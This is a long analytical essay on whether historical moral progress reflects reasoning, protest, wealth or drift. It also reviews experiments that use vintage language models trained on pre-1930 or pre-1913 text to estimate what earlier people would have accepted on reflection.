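Chinese families always knew that foot-binding hurt their daughters, but most could not risk stopping until others did. In most of the other cases too, someone had clearly stated the main objection long before law or practice changed. Argument contributed to most of these changes but was not enough by itself to cause any of them.

| Practice | Early clear statement of the objection | Change in law or practice | Gap | Main causes besides argument |
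|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Gregory of Nyssa, about 380 | Abolition in most of the British Empire, 1833 | About 1,450 years | Slave revolts, the American Revolution, changes of government, payment to owners |
| Religious persecution | Castellio, 1554 | English Toleration Act, 1689 | 135 years | New rulers' need for support, stronger states |
| Torture of suspects | Ulpian, early third century | Bans in Prussia (1740) and France (1788) | About 1,500 years | New punishments that required less proof |
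| Death penalty | Beccaria, 1764 | 113 countries without it by 2024 | 260 years, unfinished | Prisons |
| Punishing sex between men | Bentham, about 1785 | Legal in England and Wales, 1967 | About 180 years | Prosecutions of prominent men |
| Duelling | No clear date | England's last fatal duel, 1852 | Centuries | Loss of prestige, ridicule in newspapers |
| Foot-binding | By 1665, when China's rulers tried to ban it | Gone from Tinghsien by 1919 | About 250 years | Marriage pledges, national shame, factory-made cloth |
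| Eating animals | Jain and Greek teachers, over 2,000 years ago | No general change | Over 2,000 years so far | Cheap meat has worked against change |

### What the gaps show

Some people had thought of objections to these practices while they lasted, but few others may have heard the objections. Gregory preached to one congregation, and Bentham's essay persuaded nobody in the nineteenth century because he left it in manuscript.

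The lengths of the gaps mean little because they depend on which dates one picks. The gap for slavery is about 1,450 years counting from Gregory, 145 from the Germantown protest and 46 from the founding of the London abolition society. Counting from the people Aristotle was answering would add seven centuries to the longest figure. For torture, Ulpian is also a doubtful starting point, because he warned that it was unreliable but didn't propose banning it.

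A long gap between an argument and a moral change also does not show that the argument made no difference. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave his crew lemon juice, and they largely escaped scurvy. The Royal Navy did not issue it generally until 1795. Bureaucracy, cost and rival theories explain much of the delay, but the navy still adopted lemon juice because it worked. Likewise, someone who freed a slave after Gregory's argument had been neglected for fourteen centuries may have done so for his reasons.

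The table is also biased, because it lists arguments whose conclusions many people now accept. People argued for slavery and duelling too, but nobody measures how long those arguments have gone unheeded.

Comparing people who heard the same argument in different circumstances is more informative. The Quakers gave up slavery in Pennsylvania but not in Barbados, which depended on it far more. This suggests that argument can change a practice when people don't depend on it too heavily. But the causes are hard to separate, since neither the argument nor the lower dependence would have been enough alone.

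### Reasoning towards moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) uses historical evidence to defend this view against sceptics. These sceptics trace moral beliefs to emotion, culture or evolution, and doubt that any of these would lead people to objective truths.

1. Over many centuries, values have become more liberal. People increasingly treat one another as equals, respect individuals and oppose needless violence and coercion.
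2. Emotion, culture and evolution do not explain why values kept moving in this direction.
3. If liberal values are objectively correct and people can slowly come to see this, the trend is what one would expect.
4. So liberal values are probably correct.

His evidence includes the end of legal slavery, the spread of votes for women and a fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He accepts that the murder rate has many causes. He also thinks that only a small minority of moral beliefs may amount to knowledge, and that a society may need centuries to acquire it. The long gaps in the table are consistent with this view, but gaps of almost any length would be too.

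In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that the same history is easier to explain without objective moral truths. But reasoning could have changed people's minds even if there are no such truths, because people can still correct factual mistakes and notice when they are inconsistent.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. A woman who has to justify her conduct to her neighbours needs reasons they could accept too, not just that it benefits her, so she has to treat her interests as no more important than theirs. She may then find it hard to explain why people in the next village, or eventually animals, should count for less.

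The Quakers and the Catholic bishops of 1965 fit this account fairly well, since both extended principles they already held. Fitzhugh fits it badly, because when he noticed that slavery contradicted equality, he rejected equality. The treatment of animals is a bigger problem for the account. Singer's argument against factory farming has been famous for fifty years and may have persuaded some people, but few societies have accepted its conclusion, and the number of animals in factory farms has grown enormously.

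### Learning from the people who were wronged

Elizabeth Anderson is more pessimistic about what comfortable people can work out by themselves. In a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*, she argues that power distorts moral reasoning. A slaveholder has an interest in believing that slavery is fair, and he can ignore or punish the people best placed to correct him. Petitions, boycotts and revolts make it harder for him and his allies to avoid criticism. They also show that people whom slaveholders called contented or incapable can organise and demand respect. Abolition then tested predictions, such as the claim that freed people would not work.

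On Anderson's view, protest can be part of reflection, because it supplies facts and arguments that the powerful had kept out of the discussion. Acceptance of gay people spread as they came out to their friends and families, which fits this view well. Her theory also explains why Gregory's sermon had so little effect, since a bishop's argument gave slaves no means of confronting their owners.

But protest can succeed without changing anyone's moral views. The rebels of Saint-Domingue defeated their owners, whether or not they changed their owners' minds, and Napoleon later tried to reverse the result. One sign of learning would be that former opponents kept the new rule after the threat had passed and could explain what they had got wrong.

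The theory also does little to explain changes that the victims did not campaign for. Suspects under torture had no protest movement, and the girls whose families stopped binding their feet were small children. Forethought makes the related point that future people cannot complain if nobody brings them into existence. If societies learn mainly from protest, they may go on neglecting anyone who cannot protest.

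### Security, wealth and energy

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution left humans able to develop different kinds of morality in different environments. Where disease, hunger or raids are common, suspicion of strangers helps people survive. People in safer conditions can extend their concern to outsiders and question the rules they grew up with. Buchanan and Powell give reasoning a role in this change, but they think it depends on security. They also warn that leaders can revive the old suspicion by convincing people that outsiders threaten them.

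Attacks on Jews in medieval and early modern Europe rose after cold growing seasons, which supports the view that material security makes people more tolerant. Britain's wealth may also have made it easier to give up the slave trade. But the United States grew much richer between 1970 and 2009 and imprisoned far more people, and richer people also buy more meat. Security may make it easier to include outsiders, but it does not determine which outsiders people include.

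*Testing Moral Progress*, a post by Robin Hanson, argues that rising wealth explains changes in values much better than the discovery of moral truth does. Hanson also warns that the differences between rich and poor people within a country can be unlike those between rich and poor countries. For example, people in rich societies have far fewer children than people in poor ones, even where rich and poor people in the same society have similar numbers. This weakens Ghenis's suggestion that greater wealth would make everyone more accepting of same-sex relations, because Ghenis bases it partly on a comparison of rich and poor Americans.

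In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris explains moral change mainly by how societies get their energy. He thinks values that suit a society's way of getting energy tend to displace those that don't. Foragers moved around in small bands and owned little, so they tended to value equality, though they tolerated a good deal of violence. Farming societies needed a lot of organised labour and accepted kings, masters and the authority of husbands. Societies that burn coal and oil do better with mobile, educated workers, and have come to value equality and peace.

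His theory explains why slavery was so common among farming societies, and why duties to ancestors weakened once most families stopped living from inherited land. It is much worse at explaining when moral changes happened. The Quakers gave up slaves before Pennsylvania industrialised, and England began to tolerate dissenters while most of its people still lived from farming. Early industry even increased the demand for slaves, because British mills bought cotton from American plantations.

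### Values that adapt or drift

In *Value evolution*, Goetz claims that people adopt a moral advance when it benefits those in power. He says that Christianity taught slaves to obey, so Rome's rulers needed fewer soldiers to exploit people. He also says that admiration for fighting declined once modern weapons made war too destructive, and that the northern United States opposed slavery because its farms did not need slaves and its manufacturers were competing with the South for political power.

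Readers of the post found several historical errors.

- Goetz describes Rome as an empire that had to keep conquering new land until Christianity offered a cheaper means of control. One reader replied that the empire reached its greatest extent around AD 100 and had grown little in the century before, while Christianity became officially tolerated only in the early fourth century.
- Goetz says slavery gave the South enough votes to pass tariffs that favoured producers of raw materials. In fact the South bitterly opposed federal tariffs.
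- He claims that mechanical reapers and other machines were already making slavery uneconomical, and that the South would have abandoned it within about fifteen years. But farmers did not widely use machines to pick cotton until the middle of the twentieth century.
- He argues that the North's short growing season made it wasteful to keep slaves all year. A reader pointed out that factories can use workers all year, so industry should have made slavery more attractive there.

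The growing-season explanation also has the problem that every northern colony had slaves before the American Revolution, so a cold climate had not kept slavery out. Goetz admitted that his account of Rome was at best an oversimplification. When another reader suggested that a costly moral choice would refute his theory, he replied that he had not meant the theory literally and that it only needed to be mostly true. Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade is a large exception. Readers also mentioned Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, which is hard to explain by the interests of the powerful.

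Goetz separately argues that nobody could ever have evidence of moral improvement, because any society that thought older values were better would adopt them, so every society will prefer its own. One reader objected that this would also rule out evidence that *knowledge* has improved, because nobody can keep believing something while thinking an older, contrary belief is more accurate. The objection is a good one, because people can find other evidence that their views are better, even though their preference for those views is not itself evidence.

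In his essays on cultural drift, Hanson agrees with Goetz that cultures evolve, but denies that modern changes are generally adaptive. In the past there were many small cultures, and war, famine and disease destroyed those whose customs worked badly. Now a few very large cultures cover most of the world, and they rarely collapse. Hanson thinks their values therefore drift, sometimes in harmful directions, and his main example is birth rates too low to replace the population.

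Drift is a plausible explanation for changes that few people argued for, such as the decline of honour or of interest in distant relatives. It also fits the rise and fall of American support for the death penalty. It explains the Quakers' change less well, because they debated it for decades and could say what it was for. Cultural evolution can also have a direction. The philosopher Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* that it can produce and accumulate moral improvements, and that explaining them doesn't require moral realism.

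### Which arguments gain ground

Most of these theories make only loose predictions, but Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling have developed one that predicts which opinions will spread and how fast. It separates moral arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, which nearly everyone responds to, from those about loyalty, authority and purity, which persuade mainly conservatives. A position that draws more support from the first group has what they call an argument advantage.

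In their model, everyone is either liberal or conservative. Let *l*, *c* and *p* be the shares of liberals, conservatives and the whole population who hold the position with the advantage. In each round, a person has a chance *d* of hearing an argument from someone chosen at random. If the argument is for the opposite view, it normally has a chance *s* of persuading them. That chance is smaller by a proportion *a* for liberals who already hold the position with the advantage.

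change among liberals = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

change among conservatives = ds(p − c)

Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, each group is evenly split, and *d* is 0.4, *s* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.5. In the first round, 100 liberal opponents hear an argument for the position and 20 accept it, while 100 liberal supporters hear an argument against it and 10 accept it. Liberal support rises from 500 to 510. Among conservatives, 20 people switch each way. But the position now has a slight majority overall, so in the next round conservatives hear arguments for it slightly more often than arguments against it, and their support begins to rise too.

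In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tested the theory against surveys from 94 societies since the 1980s. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well various arguments could support each side of 33 moral questions. The correlation between a position's argument advantage and its change in popularity was 0.63, which means the advantage accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the variation. In two smaller analyses that the researchers had specified in advance, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.54. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest advantage and rose fastest. The odds that a person considered homosexuality justifiable almost doubled each decade.

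Earlier work on the United States found similar patterns. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.79 across 35 policies, after adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a study of 74 issues and quotes Strimling's explanation that opinion on euthanasia moves slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

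Some of the global study's predictions were clearly wrong. Arguments about fairness favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this has fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration changed people's concerns. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, although arguments about harm count against it. The study also contains fewer than 33 separate tests, because homosexuality, premarital sex, adultery and abortion each appear in more than one of its 33 questions.

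The researchers also measured the arguments after most of the change had happened, which is a problem because people may find it easier to think of good arguments for a position once it is popular. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tried to predict 63 American opinions in 2018 from survey results up to 2010. Their typical error was about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for extending past trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. When they started from 2016 instead, the theory did no better than extending past trends. The 2010 result is encouraging, but it was not a real forecast because the argument scores came from surveys after 2010.

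Even if the theory is correct, it does not show that people became more reflective. Nobody in the model learns a fact, weighs both sides or checks whether their beliefs fit together. Liberals respond to the arguments they already find relevant, and conservatives move because they hear one side more often. Under the same equations, opinion would become stricter in a society where everyone responded to arguments about purity and authority but only some people responded to arguments about harm and fairness.

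Arguments about harm and fairness may be the most likely to win open discussions in a diverse society, because people with different religions and traditions share those concerns. This does not show that Aquinas would have accepted such arguments after careful thought, since he believed that offences against God were worse than offences against people.

People may also use arguments they do not believe. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research which found that people often invoke harm strategically in debates about women's control of their bodies. Such arguments could still persuade listeners, but they would not explain why speakers hold their views. Experiments on whether the arguments persuade people have had mixed results. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling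 (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues, and Strimling and colleagues cite the results as support for their theory.

Wealth and argument could also jointly cause moral change. Strimling and colleagues discuss the theory that people who grow up in prosperous societies care less about economic security and more about individual rights. If the theory is right, wealth could determine which arguments people find convincing, and those arguments could then determine which opinions spread.

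### A philosophical argument and a hundred dollars

An experiment can show more directly whether an argument changes behaviour. Singer has long argued that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond should also give money to save children far away. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, including Singer, tested a version of this argument in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020). They added the point that evolution may explain why people care more about those nearby, and that this is no reason to think distant children matter less.

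The researchers recruited 1,260 Americans and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed checks on their attention and speed. Each person had a chance of winning $100 and could pledge part of it to a charity for poor children. Some first read the argument, some read an emotional appeal with a photograph of a child, some read both, and the rest read neither. People who read the argument pledged $41.83 on average, compared with $35.66 for those who read neither. Those who read the emotional appeal pledged $45.51, which was not significantly more than those who read the argument.

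The difference of about $6 between the argument and no appeal is weak evidence. It was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and their 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. People were also promising money they had not yet won, and nobody checked whether they gave more a month later. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, which reports three later experiments, calls the existing evidence on rational appeals inconclusive. The result is similar to those of the Riverside classes on meat, where an argument changed behaviour somewhat but most people carried on much as before.

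### Why countries are not independent evidence

If many countries had reached the same moral view independently, that would be good evidence that something about the view, or about human reasoning, led them there. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, give three other explanations of why so many countries have moved towards liberal values.

1. There was a single wave of change, which could easily have been a different one. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian.
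2. Modern economies favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies grow richer. The trend might then stop in a world where human labour no longer had economic value.
3. Global trade and the risk of war reward countries for resembling one another.

None of these explanations requires anyone to have reasoned their way to a better view, and none gives a reason to expect further improvement. If the second is right, countries that become rich without much Western influence should still become liberal, whereas if the first or third is right, values should follow power and trade. Hong Kong and Canada had similar growth in income but different growth in acceptance of homosexuality, which suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation.

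Counting countries exaggerates the evidence if the countries influenced one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In the same way, if thirty students give the same exam answer but 29 of them copied it from the thirtieth, their agreement is no better evidence that the answer is right than one student's answer.

Many countries changed because they copied others or had no choice. Britain pressed other governments to give up the slave trade, and the victors of the Second World War imposed democratic constitutions on West Germany and Japan. The United States government put heavy pressure on the Mormon Church to abandon polygamy, and in 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People can therefore come to sincerely hold a view that was forced on them, and keeping it does not show that they would have reached it by reflection.

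Power can spread any moral view. Britain pressed other countries to end the slave trade, but it also imposed a ban on gay sex in India. A count of countries in 1900 could have shown wide agreement that gay sex should be a crime, but much of it would have come from colonial rule.

Some imitation is still useful as evidence. A government that studies another country's experience and adopts its law has learned something, though it has not made a separate discovery.

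Arguments that groups developed with little contact with each other are better evidence of reflection than laws that spread through empires. Jains in India and followers of Pythagoras in the Greek world both objected to killing animals, probably without much influence on each other. But both groups believed that souls are reborn in other bodies, so some of their agreement may have come from this shared factual belief rather than from similar reflection about animals.

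## Whether earlier people would have accepted present values on reflection

A follower of Pythagoras who avoided meat because he believed in rebirth might have gone back to eating it if he lost that belief, or he might have found that he cared about animals anyway. His response matters more here than how much opinion about meat has changed since his time. A later view is alien to him in the strong sense if a world run on it would contain almost nothing he cares about. A view he would accept after learning the facts and hearing the arguments is not alien in that sense, though it may shock him at first.

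Earlier people's refusal to accept present values on reflection is weaker evidence that those values are alien, because someone might reject a later view forever and still find much to value in a society that holds it. A medieval Christian, for example, would find much to value in a city full of families, churches and hospitals.

Acceptance also counts as reflective only if people knew the facts, heard both sides and were free to refuse. Augustine's grateful converts and today's Mormons, whose ancestors gave up polygamy under government pressure, therefore don't show what people would accept on reflection.

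### The time-traveller test

One of the readers of *Value evolution* who disagreed about a visitor from ancient Rome also imagined a modern person sent back to Rome. He thought the modern traveller would be horrified by slavery and gladiators, while the Roman would only be surprised that people could manage without them.

The gladiators are the weakest of these examples. Romans also watched plays and chariot races, so they already had ways to entertain a crowd that didn't depend on killing. Cicero admitted that some people found the fights cruel, but thought that watching condemned criminals fight had taught spectators to face pain and death. A Roman who agreed with him would think the modern world had lost a way of teaching this.

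Another reader replied that a visitor from the past might complain that races intermarry, women have authority over men, gay people go unpunished and single mothers feel no shame. He suggested that anyone who doubted this should ask a racist grandmother.

People who have lived through a change in values are better evidence than an imagined Roman brought to the present. Many older Americans came to accept same-sex relations after 1991, whereas opinion on premarital sex changed mainly because younger people replaced older ones. People who live through moral change seem to accept some new judgements and keep rejecting others. They also have decades to get used to the new judgements, whereas the Roman reacts on arrival. His first reaction reflects the values he already has and is weak evidence of what he would think after ten years of reading and conversation.

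The first reader also pointed to real people from isolated societies, who he said adapt quickly to modern life and are rarely horrified by it. He cited Charles Darwin's travel writing, but Darwin's best-known case supports him only in part. Jemmy Button, a boy from Tierra del Fuego, spent about a year in England, where he adapted well and became fond of gloves and polished shoes. HMS *Beagle* took him home in 1833. When Darwin saw him again the following year, he had returned to his people's way of life and did not want to go back to England.

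A third reader objected that most people in history thought morals were getting worse, as in the Greek myth of the Ages of Man. Someone answered that these people may have thought their ancestors were better at living up to the same standards. If so, an ancient Greek might see modern people as failing to keep the old values rather than as holding new ones.

### Three verdicts

The ban on torturing suspects comes closest to what the first reader expected. Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans, the French lawyer who answered Beccaria in 1767, thought that many guilty people would escape if courts gave up torture. If he saw a modern court use fingerprints, DNA tests and camera footage to convict a murderer who had not confessed, he would have little reason to defend torture. But he would accept the ban because torture was no longer needed, while many people today would refuse to torture a suspect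 even if it worked. He might want torture back if the new kinds of evidence failed.

Whether a visitor from the past would come to reject slavery depends on the visitor. Some Roman lawyers thought that slavery went against nature. The jurist Florentinus defined it that way in a passage that survives in Justinian's *Digest* of Roman law, though the courts still enforced slavery. A Roman who agreed with him might be relieved to learn that a rich society can do without slaves. Aristotle would be harder to persuade. Meeting educated descendants of the peoples he called barbarians might change his view of their abilities, but not his belief in natural rank. A visitor who owned four hundred slaves might not listen at all, because he would have a fortune to lose.

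Aquinas would be harder still to persuade about religion. He mainly feared what heresy did to souls after death, and nobody could show him that those souls were safe, even if a modern city showed him that churches that consider each other heretical can coexist peacefully. He might still change his mind about using force against heretics. The Catholic bishops of 1965 rejected it while sharing many of his beliefs, but they are an imperfect guide to what he would have concluded because they grew up in the modern world. Like them, he might agree to leave heretics alone but still believe that societies owe God worship, and he would then be appalled by a city where most people never pray.

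### Arguments that start from the answer

Anyone who knows a little history can write a speech that leads a Roman, step by step, from his own beliefs to modern ones. In *Archimedes's Chronophone*, Yudkowsky gives a reason not to treat such speeches as strong evidence of what earlier people would have accepted. He imagines a telephone to the Greek mathematician Archimedes that transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of her words.

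If the caller recommends votes for women because her own society approves of them, Archimedes hears a recommendation of something his own society approves of, such as rule by a virtuous tyrant. If she instead gives a careful philosophical argument that everyone should be equal before the law, he hears an equally careful argument that rich male landowners should have special privileges. This happens because she looked for reasons to believe what people around her already believed, and the same method in Syracuse produces a defence of privilege.

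Yudkowsky uses the story to make a point about how moral change begins. Someone who already opposes slavery can easily think of arguments against it, but the first people to turn against it can't have done so by looking for ways to persuade others, because nobody looks for such arguments until they have changed sides. In the story, only real doubts get through, so if the caller has seriously wondered whether the scientific method is flawed, Archimedes may hear a serious doubt about deferring to authority.

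One reader suggested talking to Archimedes about plant rights. This follows the rules well, since plant rights sound absurd to most people now, as abolishing slavery may have to most people then. Another reader objected that the telephone could not work even in fiction, because no modern idea has a single ancient equivalent. That criticism is fair, but the point about arguments doesn't depend on the telephone working.

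Bernard Williams's claim that the Greeks could have seen the injustice of slavery using only their own ideas is open to doubt because he knew which answer he was looking for. George Fitzhugh defended slavery by starting from a concern he shared with his opponents, the fate of workers too old or ill to work. If a clever writer can lead people from shared concerns to either conclusion, one such argument is weak evidence of where reflection would lead them.

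Still, an argument can be sound even if its author knew the conclusion in advance. A fair test would give the Roman the best arguments that abolitionists and slaveholders could write, then see which ones he still accepted after examining both sides. People who reached a view long before it was common are also better evidence than a speech written today. Gregory of Nyssa condemned owning people in a society that took slavery for granted, so at least one person of his time could reach that view from its beliefs.

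### Shared values with different weights

A Roman is more likely to be persuaded if he and the person arguing with him value some of the same things. The best-known evidence that they would comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse. They searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour:

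- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property.

They found 962 such judgements, and people considered the behaviour good in all but one. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he was not afraid of others.

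This makes it likely that each of these societies would see some value in the others, but it is much weaker evidence that they would agree about particular practices. Slaveholders appealed to deference and property, which are both on the list. A rule to help one's group doesn't specify how to treat outsiders. The study also looked only for kinds of cooperation, so it could not show how many societies valued chastity or worship for their own sake.

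People can also share values and give them very different weights. In 1851 a farmer in Ohio finds a runaway slave in his barn. Federal law requires him to help return the man if a marshal asks. He and his neighbour both believe in obeying the law, respecting property and helping people in need. The farmer hides the man, while his neighbour would have sent for the marshal, though they may agree about every fact. If the neighbour always puts property first, his concern for people in need never affects what he does when the two conflict, and in those cases he is hard to distinguish from someone who has no such concern.

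The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that nobody has shown that two cultures disagree fundamentally about morality. To show this, a researcher would have to rule out the possibility that they hold different factual beliefs, or that the same act means different things to them. One case she examines comes from *Hopi Ethics* (1954), the philosopher Richard Brandt's study of the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children tied birds by the legs with string and played with them roughly, often until the birds died, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but did not find one. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans probably had different basic attitudes to animals' suffering.

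Moody-Adams doubts that an outsider could rule out every other explanation. It is also unclear whether white Americans cared much more about birds, since their farmers were moving chickens into crowded sheds at the time. But her standard is so demanding that it would be just as hard to show that two cultures fundamentally *agree*. In the American experiments on the death penalty, people who strongly believed in retribution hardly changed their views after weeks of study. This evidence falls well short of her standard, but it gives some reason to expect that disagreement can persist after people learn a good deal about an issue.

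### Asking a modern model to imitate the past

Language models offer a rough substitute for interviewing ancient Romans or Aquinas. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore answer questions.

The simplest method is to tell a modern model what year to imagine. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six modern models do this for recent decades. It used survey questions that pollsters had asked in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022, for a total of 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. The models had to predict what percentage of people chose each answer in each year.

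The models often predicted opinion well for one of the two years but predicted change poorly. When opinion had shifted substantially, they usually got the direction right but underestimated the size. Among pairs with at least a moderate shift, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from a single year in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 per cent. For example, Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but one model gave similar predictions for both years.

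A model that makes the opinions of 1999 look too much like those of 2022 will probably do worse with the thirteenth century, for which there are no opinion polls and much less text. Its imitation of Aquinas might accept modern values easily because the imitation already held many of them.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) went further and retrained Meta's Llama 3 on 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other documents from 1221 to 2022. They made two versions of the model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. To measure the values of these 18 models, they took 1,868 questions from existing questionnaires and collections of moral dilemmas, then expanded them to 5,104 by varying the form of the questions and adding model-written scenarios. They scored the answers on 19 scales. But Llama 3 had already learned from enormous amounts of modern text,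 and further training on medieval books does not reliably remove what it learned.

Qiu and colleagues want AI systems to learn how morals improve, so that they do not entrench present moral errors. In one of their tests, an AI predicts the values of later centuries from those of earlier ones, and it scores higher the closer its values are to those of the models representing the later centuries. An AI could therefore score well by predicting how conquest or cheap energy affects values. A high score would be evidence that the AI can forecast how values change, but not that people in the earlier century would have accepted the later values on reflection.

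### Models that learn only from old books

A vintage language model avoids the problem with Llama 3 because it learns only from text written before a chosen date. One of the largest is talkie-1930, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026. It learned from about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1930.

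Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral judgements with those of GPT-5.5, a modern model. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences and had each model complete them many times. The models gave opposite judgements on ten of the twelve. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony, and called spanking a child "justifiable".

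Eight of the twelve sentences came from Gallup polls first conducted between the 1930s and the 1960s. Talkie's usual answer matched majority opinion on five of the eight, and guessing would match about four. The polls came after talkie's cut-off date, so some of the mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion. Even so, this is weak evidence that talkie represents what people in 1930 believed.

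Yakura and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 240 adults in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Each participant talked with the model, tried to predict how it had completed four of the sentences, and talked with it again. Before and after these tasks, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest and good today, and how much people valued these things about 100 years ago.

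At first, both groups thought people had cared more about these things 100 years ago than they do today. Earlier research by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert suggests that this belief in moral decline is common and probably mistaken. Among people who talked with talkie, the average rating for 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, and the belief in decline disappeared. In the other group, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

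These participants were like the modern visitor to Rome, and they came away with a lower opinion of the past. They were no more likely than the other group to say that the conversation had made them reconsider their own values. However, the experiment measured changes in living people, which is the opposite of testing whether earlier people would accept *present* values. Its other results also need some caution because Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as cut-off date, participants knew which kind of model they had, and the researchers measured the effect only minutes later.

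### Later knowledge and missing voices

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They suggest that such models could help researchers study social values, but they did not test TypewriterLM's moral opinions. The closest they came was asking it, in an appendix, what nine words mean. It described a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and its answer about matches did not mention the kind that people strike.

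Their work shows how hard it is to keep later knowledge out. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, a series that began in 1789 and that the collection had apparently treated as old. Luo and colleagues also note that talkie could name the American president in 1936. In their tests, the models showed knowledge of at most 0.6 per cent of the events after their cut-off dates. But later values are harder to detect than later events. A modern editor's preface that calls slavery monstrous may affect the model's judgements without containing any date or fact that shows the preface is modern.

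Modern values can also enter a model when it is trained to hold a conversation. Developers usually train it on examples that modern models have written or scored, and Luo and colleagues criticise talkie for relying on feedback from a modern model. They restricted TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the". But a modern model still wrote the questions for their smaller set of 1,000 examples and helped choose which answers to keep.

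The old text represents some people far better than others. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text. Only 0.07 per cent comes from records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, which contain the words of many servants, labourers and thieves. Because so few American slaves were allowed to learn to read, a model of American opinion in 1850 would learn far more from slaveholders than from the people they owned. It might show how educated slaveholders argued, but it would be a poor guide to what Americans as a whole thought.

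### Trying to change a model's mind

A direct test would ask a vintage model for its moral judgments, give it modern facts and arguments, and then ask again. If the model dropped its objection to interracial marriage after learning that such marriages can be happy, the objection would resemble a factual mistake. Participants in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues tried something similar without being asked, often pointing out that talkie endorsed equality in general but denied it to particular groups. The researchers did not test whether this changed its judgments. They suggest a game in which players would have to persuade a vintage model using arguments that make sense in its own period.

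In a serious version, the researchers would probably have to write in old-fashioned English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.5 to 39 per cent, while the score of GPT-2 XL, a model trained on modern text, fell from 49.9 to 41.1. The researchers would also be arguing for conclusions they already held, which is the problem in Yudkowsky's story. They should therefore give the same model equally skilful arguments for slavery or religious persecution, to check whether it is merely easy to persuade.

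An unchanged verdict would also be weak evidence if the model could not follow the argument. TypewriterLM correctly answers 43 per cent of a set of easy school science questions, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

Even a capable model's answer would not come from a person's reflection. A person who changes her mind about slavery may have to free her servants and face her neighbours, and she can spend years wondering whether she was right, whereas a model produces words that are likely to come next, given its training. Luo and colleagues used 30 dialogues to teach TypewriterLM to hold longer conversations. Half came from sources such as literary dialogues and catechisms (religious lessons in question-and-answer form), and half from debates in the British Parliament. Pupils in a catechism rarely correct the teacher, and politicians rarely admit in debate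 that their opponents have convinced them. Whether the model gives way in an argument may depend more on examples like these than on what anyone alive in 1913 would have come to believe.

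## What the record implies about idealised human values and AI goals

People alive today may one day seem as mistaken to their descendants as Aristotle seems to people now. Robin Hanson thinks this possibility explains much of the fear of AI. In his view, people dread any future that differs greatly from the present, and AI has given them an unusually clear look at one.

1. People raised in different cultures come to value very different things.
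2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. In the next century or so, that pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold.
4. So our descendants will soon have very different values from ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI.
5. Anyone who fears AI because its values may differ from ours has the same reason to fear our descendants.

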